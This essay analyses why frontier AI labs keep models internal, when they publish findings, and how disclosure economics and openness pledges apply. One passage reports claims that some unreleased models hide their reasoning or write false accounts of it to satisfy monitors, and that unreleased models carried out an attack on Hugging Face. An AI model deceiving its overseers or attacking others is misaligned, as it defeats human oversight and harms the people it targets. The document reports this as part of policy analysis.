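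The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, gives a better idea of the delay. As SCSP reads the index, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 158. The best American score had risen by a little over a point a month since January 2025, so this five-point gap represents about four months of progress, which is shorter than Abramovitch's estimate of six to twelve months.

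Distillation can make a competitor look closer to the lead than it is. Buck and Anders of Redwood Research note in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that a company that copies a model this way can match its abilities while its own methods are still well behind. The company would then struggle to take the lead, and might fall back if it lost access to the stronger model's answers.

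They also estimate that working inside a frontier lab is about as useful to an outside safety researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The estimate covers only knowledge that helps make AI safe, so it is weak evidence of how long a competitor would need to build the same model. Individual secrets can last longer. By their account, OpenAI kept the work that led to o1 secret for ten months.

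If selling access lets competitors catch up sooner, a lab may earn more by keeping its model in-house. Suppose the lab in the earlier example is four months ahead of an open-weight model that anyone can run for 0.1 per unit. If it sells access for a fee of 0.5, it earns about 0.23 a month during those four months and 0.08 a month afterwards, or 1.56 over a year. If it keeps the model in-house, it earns 0.25 a month until competitors catch up and 0.03 a month after that. Keeping the model would therefore earn more over the year if it delayed competitors by more than about a month and a half.

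But that assumes the lab would be as good at its customers' business as they are. If the lab could earn only half as much as its customers could, selling access would be better even if secrecy held competitors off for the whole year.

Nobody has measured how long withholding a model delays competitors. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos are a partial test, and the delay seems to have been short. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that less than six months after the Mythos preview, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, rivalled Mythos at hacking. Z.ai may have had help from more accessible models, since the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse it of collecting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

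## Models that companies use but do not release

Competitors can't copy a model through its answers if only the lab's own staff can use it. Researchers call this internal deployment. For most models it is a stage before release, but a company could also use a model internally and never sell access to it.

### How long outsiders have waited

In August 2025, the researchers Delaney and Acharya wrote in AI Frontiers that companies keep the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in-house for months before releasing them. They approved of the delays when labs used them for testing. But they expected the delays to get longer as models became better at AI research, and thought labs might never release some important systems.

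OpenAI's early releases came after long delays, about seven months for GPT-4 and ten for the work behind o1. Redwood Research believes that competition has since pushed labs to release models soon after they finish training and testing them.

The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. According to the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests and risks, staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. Before that, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, its first such review. Outsiders got access six weeks later, on April 7. Anthropic started with roughly 50 partners and added about 150 more on June 2, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The first partners had to maintain important software and could use the model only for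 cybersecurity.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public, but on June 9, 15 weeks after its staff had started using that model, it released a successor, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 comes with classifiers, programs that screen users' requests. If they detect a request about hacking or risky biology, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the public caught up in ordinary work but not in hacking.

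The US government then interrupted access to both models by imposing export controls in mid-June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 for a shorter period, from the start of its preview on June 26 to its public release on July 9. Two White House offices had asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a release. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access and that the government was approving them "customer by customer".

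These dates show when outsiders got access, but labs rarely say when their staff did. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, OpenAI's staff apparently used GPT-5.5 before the public could, and Anthropic's staff did the same with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The paper doesn't specify how long they used the models internally before release.

By November 2026, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' next models could be released at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. An unreleased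 version of Claude had already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so such models certainly exist. But the sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't give test scores or dates that would show how many months ahead of the public models they are.

### What a company gains by keeping a model

One gain is faster research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic's staff reported becoming four times as productive, on average, with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's models did not necessarily improve four times as fast, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't doubled its pace of progress, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. If Mythos Preview made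 research 20% faster, the company gained three weeks of progress from 15 weeks of use.

Anthropic would have gained those three weeks even if it had sold access from the first day. Withholding a model helps a lab's research position only by denying the same help to competitors. Competitors have models of their own, so they lose only the difference between the withheld model and the best one they can already use.

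*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 AI researchers clearly addressed whether labs would release models that can do AI research. Half expected labs to keep these models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant described a compromise in which a lab never releases its largest model but sells cheaper models distilled from it. The lab would then keep most of its customers and still have a better model for itself.

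A company might also use its best model to build products that others can't. Big Technology argued in July 2026 that this is most attractive to a lab with a narrow lead. A lab far ahead should sell access at a high price. If several labs are tied, each should sell the best products it can build. But a lab slightly ahead can't charge much for access, and its customers may use the model to build competing products. Such a lab may do better to keep the model and leave those customers with the previous generation.

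The contract-review example from the discussion of metered access suggests the opposite. The lab's model costs nothing to run, and the lab and ten other firms sell reviews. Suppose that using the best alternative model costs those ten firms an extra amount per review, which grows with the lab's lead. The lab can keep its model to itself, or it can also let the ten firms use it for a fee equal to that extra cost.

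| Extra cost of the alternative | Lab's income if it keeps the model | Lab's income if it also sells access |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (narrow lead) | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 (wide lead) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

This fee leaves the firms' costs the same whichever model they use, so the lab earns money from selling access without making them stronger competitors. Keeping the model to itself loses the lab money unless its lead is so wide that the other firms can't compete at all.

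Big Technology's argument can still work if selling the model does harm that the fee doesn't cover. Competitors might distil the model and end a narrow lead sooner. An exclusive product might also win customers who stay after the lead has gone, as companies often do once they have trained their staff on a piece of software. But the case for keeping the model then depends on copying or customer loyalty, because a narrow lead isn't enough by itself.

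Big Technology also acknowledged the main objection, that a lab would probably destroy its revenue from access just as it was preparing to sell shares. The loss would be hard to make up later. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that a frontier model loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears. If a model earns most of its fees in its first six months and the delay does not slow rivals, a lab that holds it back for three months may lose half of those fees.

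Altman has publicly rejected the idea. He told an interviewer in July that he wanted to put the best AI "in everyone's hands" and that concentrated power over AI was terrifying. In August he again warned against letting a few companies or people control AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Altman sells access to AI, so he would be likely to say this, and he could change his mind. But OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 as soon as the government allowed it.

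### Other reasons to hold a model back

A lab may withhold a model for reasons unrelated to beating competitors. The model might help criminals, the lab might not have enough chips to serve everyone, or the government might ask it to wait. The lab might also fear that spies will steal the weights or that it can't control the model. Each of these reasons, like the profit motive, would lead a lab to behave somewhat differently.

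| Reason | Who gets access | When access widens | What the lab says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from exclusive use | Staff, and customers who don't compete with the lab | When rivals catch up or the lab has something better | Little that would help rivals |
| Danger of misuse | Users the lab can vet, especially defenders | When safeguards work or defenders have fixed the weaknesses | Specific warnings, with test results |
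| Too little computing power | Whoever pays most | When more chips arrive | That capacity is short |
| Government request | Customers the government approves | When the government agrees | That the government asked |
| Fear of theft | Few people, even among staff | When security improves | Little about how it stores the model |
| Loss of control | Almost nobody, including staff | When researchers learn to control the model | Evidence of bad behaviour |

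A lab's own statements are the least reliable guide to a profit motive. A lab will keep quiet if it wants to surprise its competitors, but may boast if it needs investors. In September 2026, Altman told reporters to take his word that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

### What the cases suggest

The risk of misuse best explains the restrictions on Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers without help, and it gave access to organisations that could fix them. It also published a system card of more than 240 pages, far more than a lab would want to disclose if it hoped to hide its progress. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain why partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, since searching for security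 flaws can use as much computing power as any other task. A shortage may still have limited the number of partners, and the high price is consistent with that.

The timing also suggests that Anthropic did not plan to keep the model to itself for as long as it gave an advantage. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It released Fable 5 a week later, once it had safeguards that it considered strong enough. One competitor was much closer than that. On June 26, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the company's new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while writing only about a third as much text.

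Fears of theft and of losing control of the model explain less about this case, because Anthropic let its staff use the model widely after a single day's review. But those fears probably influenced the details. For example, Anthropic required the new partners to meet its security standards, and the review was a precaution against losing control.

Anthropic may still have benefited commercially from restricting Mythos Preview. Its policy on catastrophic risks didn't require the restriction, and the company could use the model for any kind of work while its partners could use it for only one. Exclusivity was also good advertising. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the first partners, and within days the board of an Asian lender had called in its chief executive to explain how the lender could get access too, according to *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models*.

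The government's request explains almost all of the delay in releasing GPT-5.6. Officials approved the customers, and the public release came a day after Quartz reported that the administration had cleared it. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the request and said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. A company that wanted to keep its model to itself would have welcomed a reason to delay. Safety testing may also account for some of the delay, since Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't describe them, as Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*.

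The clearest sign of a profit motive comes from a model that Anthropic did release, Fable 5. Its classifiers also detect attempts to use the model for frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. At first, Anthropic weakened the answers to such requests without telling users. After protests, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic now tells users when Opus 4.8 has answered instead.

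Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up developers whose models would be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. Critics doubt this, and *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* compares the restriction to Google barring people from using its search engine to work on competing ones. A proposal on the programmer Simon Willison's blog offers a sharper test of the claim. If the aim is to stop AI from speeding up its own development, the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else should have access. The frontier would then stop advancing while others caught up.

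The classifiers block requests by subject, so they would stop careful developers as well as careless ones. Anthropic could reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than other people's, but that would justify refusing only the careless developers. The restriction therefore fits the profit explanation at least as well as the safety explanation. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* treats such restrictions as ordinary business, since competitors soon copy released models and drive down their price, and describes only the justification as unusual.

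It is harder to tell why companies have not released the models in Mills's report. Sources say that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them, which is a reason for companies neither to release them nor to use them internally. Unreleased models were responsible for an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If companies withheld these models only because they feared losing control of them, they would restrict their own use as tightly as everyone else's. They have taken some steps toward this. Anthropic delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, but both have also used unreleased models for mathematics.

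Employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety by releasing the models, so these employees, at least, saw commercial pressure as a push towards selling. Profit and safety could still lead to the same policy. Some people in Mills's report favour keeping the best models inside the companies and giving outsiders products built with them, for science or office work. Big Technology recommended almost exactly this as a way to make money. If a lab adopted this policy, outsiders would have trouble telling which motive was responsible, but they could look at whether the lab also limited its own use of the model and let outside safety researchers test it.

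### Could a long lead stay hidden?

To earn an informational rent, a lab needs a lead over its competitors, which can be small even when its lead over the public is large. If every lab kept its best model private for six months, the public would be six months behind, but no lab would gain an advantage over the others.

Among the top American companies, that lead seems to be short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of the rest, but later estimated the actual lead at zero to two months. A reader objected that it no longer makes sense to call any one company the leader, because each is ahead in different areas. Other competitors are further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Chinese models have trailed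 American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test, so a hidden lead wouldn't appear in them. If an open-weight model matches a lab's public model four months after the public model's release, but the lab's staff had a similar model 15 weeks before that release, the open-weight developer is about seven and a half months behind. Comparisons between American labs are less affected because each has unreleased models.

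A hidden lead could grow if the withheld model sped up research. Suppose a lab's best model doubles the lab's pace of research, while its competitors' slightly older models raise theirs by 80%. In a year, the lab makes 24 months' worth of ordinary progress and its competitors make 21.6, so the lead grows by only 2.4 months. If the competitors' models were much worse and raised their pace by only 20%, the lead would grow by 9.6 months. Faster research therefore helps a lab most when it is already well ahead or has found a method nobody else knows about, as OpenAI had with o1.

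The lab could fund such a lead by continuing to sell weaker models, as the interviewed researcher suggested, and by raising money from investors on the strength of a few impressive results. Fewer people might also need to know the secret if the lab replaced many of its researchers with AI agents. It could monitor everything the agents did, and agents don't change jobs or talk to friends at other companies.

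For now, labs employ many people who talk about unreleased models. Mills found more than two dozen sources on such models at two companies. Outsiders also test some of these models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Data centres are too large to hide, and a lab that used far more computing power than its customers needed would attract questions.

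Competitors can learn from such clues that a better model exists, but not how to build it. A hidden lead of several months is therefore quite plausible, and something like it has happened before. A lead of more than a year over every other lab would require competitors to miss the same discovery for that long, despite having similar models and probably hearing rumours that there was something to find. Such a long lead becomes more likely if AI takes over most of the research, because the leader's progress could then speed up before its competitors' did. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was still well below its human engineers at AI research, but that judgement is now half a year old.

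## Why companies announce results and withhold methods

Labs often supply such clues themselves. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published hundreds of findings from models that outsiders couldn't use. OpenAI gave away hundreds of mathematical results while losing billions of dollars a quarter. This is awkward for the argument for secrecy. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) state that argument's premise strongly in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*: whoever pays to produce information must limit its spread to earn any return at all.

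Accounting researchers have a theory of when companies volunteer information, and it explains much of this behaviour.

### When silence looks like bad news

Suppose a lab has tested a new model, and the result would add between $0 and $100 million to what investors think the lab is worth, with every value equally likely. The lab can prove the result, publishing it costs nothing, and investors know that the test took place.

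If labs never published such results, investors would assume the average, $50 million. Any lab with a better result would gain by publishing. Once those labs publish, investors infer that a silent lab's result is worth less than $50 million and assume $25 million. Every lab above $25 million then gains by publishing, which lowers the assumption to $12.5 million, and so on until only the worst possible result stays hidden. Economists call this unraveling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) derive this result for sellers who know more than their buyers.

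Real companies keep many secrets, and Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, offered a reason. Publishing has a proprietary cost, which is the harm a company suffers when rivals use what it discloses. Call this cost c, and let v be the value of a result that the lab could just as well publish or hide. Silent labs then have results spread evenly between 0 and v, worth v/2 on average, so

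v − c = v/2

and v = 2c. Labs publish anything worth more than twice the proprietary cost.

| Proprietary cost | Results that labs publish | What investors assume about a silent lab |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | All of them | Worth nothing |
| $10 million | Those above $20 million | Worth $10 million |
| $30 million | Those above $60 million | Worth $30 million |
| $50 million or more | None | Worth $50 million |

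If disclosing a result would cost a lab money, investors can no longer conclude from its silence that the result is poor, because the lab may be protecting a fairly good one.

Verrecchia assumed that the cost is the same however good the news is. This fits training methods poorly, since competitors gain more from copying a better one. Suppose instead that publication destroys a fixed share of the result's value. In this example, every lab publishes if the share is less than half, and none does if it is more than half. In the second case, publishing would leave even the lab with the best result with less than the $50 million that investors assume when it stays silent. A small difference in the harm from copying can therefore determine whether labs always or never publish a kind of information.

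Both versions assume that the lab cares what investors think today, but a lab with years of cash can wait for a good result to show up in its sales. They also assume that investors know the lab has something to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that when this isn't known, a company can hide bad news even if publishing it wouldn't help competitors, because investors can't tell whether the company is hiding something or has nothing to report.

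### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems in mathematics and related fields. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. Few companies would pay for exclusive use of a theorem, so OpenAI gave up almost no commercial advantage by releasing these results.

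OpenAI did not release the model. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists what came with the papers: versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step; ten summaries of the model's reasoning; and an estimate that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A competitor could learn from this that such a model was possible and needed fairly little computing time to run, but not how OpenAI had trained it.

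The papers also served as advertising. Arrow's buyer can't judge information without having it, but anyone can judge a model by checking a proof it wrote, without access to the model. OpenAI had done something similar in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented ten results from an early version of Astra and called Astra its next major model. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the rates it charged for its Sol model.

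Mistakes make such advertising less convincing. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Investors and customers can trust the results with Lean proofs much more.

Mathematicians can use the theorems freely, but OpenAI keeps its advantage in finding new ones. In September, a group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, made up of mathematicians who advise AI labs, had warned that private models could create a "two-tier system" in which labs advance faster than everyone else. It asked labs to stop testing such models on hard problems, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI published estimates of the computing cost but rejected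 the main request, arguing that testing its internal models on mathematics helps it build tools for scientists. It said it was working to release the model responsibly.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a new enzyme

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages and came as millions of lines of Lean code, with a short statement but no formal paper. Lean's community certified it the next day, so at first people could confirm that the proof was correct without being able to follow it. Releasing it this way could have kept the ideas behind the result hidden, but a version of 76,000 lines appeared within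 five days.

Hiding the proof would have earned Anthropic very little. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and many had assumed it in their work, so knowing privately that it was true wouldn't have led to a better product or a profitable trade. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, but only for a published proof, and Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes.

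Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, which suggests that the company wasn't using it to raise its share price. Good news before the sale could have raised the offer price, with each extra dollar per share worth roughly $800 million. Securities law discourages companies from promoting themselves around a share sale, which may have ruled out an earlier announcement. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) quotes Alpöge as calling the timing "horrible" and saying he "just could not live" if he waited longer.

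Scientists get credit for a discovery only if they publish it, and employers who let them publish can pay them less. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared job offers to biologists and found that companies offered lower salaries when they let researchers take part in open science. A lab that suppressed a proof of a famous conjecture might have to pay its mathematicians more, or lose them to a competitor.

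The enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found in September is a harder case, because biological discoveries can be worth a great deal. Anthropic published the finding but kept the model private. CNN reported in October that the system resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses. Biologists knew about CRISPR long before they turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and the valuable patents cover the tool. Nobody knew what the new system did when Anthropic announced it, so there was no product to protect. Any biologist can now look for a use, and Anthropic can too, in its own life-sciences laboratory.

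Anthropic might not have been able to keep the discovery secret anyway. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work by a team there. When another group is about to publish the same result, a company that stays silent gains little and loses the credit.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

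OpenAI's disclosure on November 22 was more commercially sensitive, because it concerned the company's own progress in building models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) included figures on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage.

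The figures show how well 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Each figure is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, so a lower number is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the number fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and has since risen at a rate of about 17% a year.

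OpenAI's published perplexity figures showed competitors that pretraining had begun to produce gains again. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by these figures, GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The figures also include an unreleased model that does better than anything OpenAI sells. A competitor that had concentrated on later stages of training might now move money back to pretraining.

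But OpenAI withheld what a competitor would most need. It didn't describe its methods. It also didn't plot the same results against the computing power used in training, which Raschka would like to see. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

Pachocki wants labs to use such figures in agreements to pace their progress. The disclosure also made OpenAI look good at a time when its revenue had stopped growing. Both motives are plausible, and a company in Verrecchia's model would likewise accept some harm from competitors to publish very good news.

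Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to follow OpenAI and publish their own figures. If unraveling worked here, they would have to do so or let people assume the worst. But labs train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores can't easily be compared, and investors have no clear standard for judging a silent lab. Even OpenAI's own trend is uncertain. The company says its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

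### Findings that are still worth hiding

These releases show that a lab can profit without withholding its findings. They can't show that labs publish everything, because nobody outside a lab can count the findings it hides. If labs hid every valuable finding and published the rest, the public record would look much as it does now, with hundreds of theorems and an enzyme that has no known use.

A finding is worth hiding when exclusive use would earn more than the credit and publicity from announcing it. For most kinds of finding, this is true only for a while.

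| Finding | Who gains from exclusive use | When hiding it stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Market forecast | Traders | After they have traded |
| Drug molecule | Drug companies | Once they have applied for a patent |
| Unknown software flaw | Criminals and intelligence agencies | When the software's maker fixes it |
| Faster way to train models | The lab that found it | When competitors find it or something better |
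| Proof of a famous conjecture | Almost nobody | Immediately |

Publishing a drug molecule too early can prevent a company from patenting it. European patent offices generally refuse to patent an invention that is already public, while American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply. A company that found a promising molecule would therefore apply for a patent before publishing.

Discoveries about AI itself are the most valuable to a lab. A discovery that let Anthropic do the same research with 10% less computing power would have saved it roughly $600 million in the first half of 2026. A competitor of similar size that read about it could save as much and use the savings to catch up. As AI models do more of the labs' research, more of their findings will be of this kind, and labs will have less reason to publish them.

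### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

Google once published its AI discoveries freely. In 2017 its researchers described the transformer, which OpenAI then used to build GPT. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, had made it harder for researchers to publish. They had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper under the new rules.

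DeepMind's six-month publication delay is longer than open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones, so by the time a paper appears, competitors may have found the same technique or a better one. The delay lets researchers claim credit eventually while denying competitors most of the benefit. DeepMind has said it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

The newspaper's sources also said the company had held back research in which Gemini looked less capable or less safe than competing models. Proprietary cost doesn't explain this well, since a competitor can't build much with the news that Gemini is worse. Dye's theory explains it better, because outsiders didn't know the research existed and so couldn't treat its absence as a bad sign.

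Nobody has measured what share of the labs' research goes unpublished. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. This shows that companies were publishing a lot before the current race began. But a company could publish more papers every year while hiding a growing share of its work. A count of papers also gives a minor paper the same weight as the one that introduced transformers.

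### Why labs don't rely on patents

A patent also lets a company publish a method and still profit from it, but companies have long doubted this protection. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing about the share of their inventions for which each kind of protection had been effective.

| Protection | New products | New processes |
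|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Training methods are processes, and a competitor could use a patented one inside its own data centre. The patent's owner might never find out, whereas a copied product is on sale for anyone to inspect. The survey is from 1994 and didn't cover software companies, but copying is probably harder to detect in AI than in manufacturing, where a process often leaves traces in the product.

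A patent application also discloses information before the company knows whether it will get a patent. Boot and Vladimirov (2024), in *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*, note that US applications become public after 18 months, although about half never lead to a patent. That delay is more than enough for a lab whose lead lasts only a few months, but a longer-lasting secret, such as a way to train models with far less computing power, might still be valuable when the application is published.

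Boot and Vladimirov nevertheless argue that companies can benefit from revealing their research to competitors. In their model, two companies improve similar products year after year. Both would earn more if they avoided competing head-on, for example by developing different features. But each is tempted to break this unspoken arrangement and usually can't tell whether the other has. Patent applications show what each company is working on, which makes cheating easier to detect and cooperation easier to sustain.

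This cooperation makes breakthroughs less likely. When existing products are more profitable, a company has less reason to replace them, so it invests less in riskier research and abandons it more readily. Its researchers expect this and put in less effort. Some companies therefore choose secrecy and fiercer competition to convince their researchers that they will see a project through. In the model, companies do this when their breakthrough has a middling chance of success, because that is when the evidence about whether to continue is most likely to be unclear.

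Boot and Vladimirov tested the theory on a US law that introduced the 18-month rule. Before the law, an application stayed confidential unless it led to a patent. Companies more affected by the law then wrote more about cooperation, relative to competition, in their annual reports, and their profit margins rose. The share of patents for improvements to existing technology also increased sharply. Counting words in annual reports measures cooperation only indirectly. But the same measure also rose where the Justice Department closed regional offices and antitrust supervision weakened, which is expected if the measure captures real cooperation. The higher margins suggest that customers paid for some of the benefit.

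OpenAI's loss figures could play a similar role to patent applications in this theory. If labs agreed to slow down, regular figures on pretraining would help each of them check whether the others were keeping to the agreement. But patent offices publish an application even if the company would later prefer to hide it, while OpenAI chose the code it tested its models on and can stop publishing the results whenever it likes. To rely on each other's figures, labs would have to agree on a common test and a fixed publication schedule. They would also need some assurance, perhaps from an outside evaluator, that no lab was leaving out its best model.

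## Pledges of openness

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit with no need to earn a financial return. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. By 2023, it would not disclose even the size of its best model.

### What "open" meant at OpenAI

The founders never planned to publish everything forever. Three weeks before the announcement, Altman suggested to Elon Musk, his future co-chair, that the board should have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Three weeks after it, the research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk about an article that warned against giving powerful AI to everyone. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building such AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that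 everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange to show that he had understood the mission didn't require giving the technology away. The quotation stops just before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

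OpenAI needed help recruiting. In early 2016 its standard offer was worth about $300,000 a year, and one researcher it wanted was earning $765,000 at Google. Musk had written that the "whole point" of the founding announcement was to attract top talent.

By January 2018, Greg Brockman, another founder, was telling Musk that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. OpenAI's public position was milder. In the Charter it adopted that April, it said it still published most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter didn't give commercial competition as a reason for publishing less.

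The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, training data, computing power and training method. In an interview with Vincent, published as *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever was asked why OpenAI had changed its approach and answered, "We were wrong." He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change.

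That answer is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement a year later that it had planned since 2016 to become more secretive. The emails support the later account of what the founders intended, but a researcher who joined in 2015 because of the announcement couldn't have known about the emails.

### Why a promise to publish gets harder to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner will later want to abandon it, even if nothing unexpected happens. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem in 1977, using patents as one example. A government promises patents to encourage invention, but is tempted to withdraw them once an invention exists, because the public would gain more if everyone could copy it. A lab that promises openness faces the opposite temptation, since it wants to share while it has nothing to protect and to stop sharing once it has made something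 valuable.

Suppose a new lab promises to publish everything, which attracts better researchers and adds $300 million to its value. Five years later it discovers a training method worth $200 million if kept secret. Publishing the method would bring new recruits and goodwill worth $50 million. The lab would bind itself at the start if it could, because it would come out $150 million ahead. But after five years it has already gained the $300 million, so it compares $50 million with $200 million and breaks the promise. Researchers who foresee this will ignore the promise, and the lab won't get the $300 million.

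A lab might still keep its pledge if breaking it would cost more than $150 million in lost trust. OpenAI seems to have lost fairly little this way, since critics complained about the GPT-4 report but customers bought the model.

OpenAI's history is only partly a case of time inconsistency, because the company also faced costs it had not foreseen. By its own account, it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year for computing power. As a non-profit, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, far short of the announced $1 billion. It then needed investors, who wanted something to own. In an email that Musk forwarded to OpenAI in 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, argued that if OpenAI couldn't compete with Google but kept publishing, it would be helping Google "for free".

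### Safety or competition

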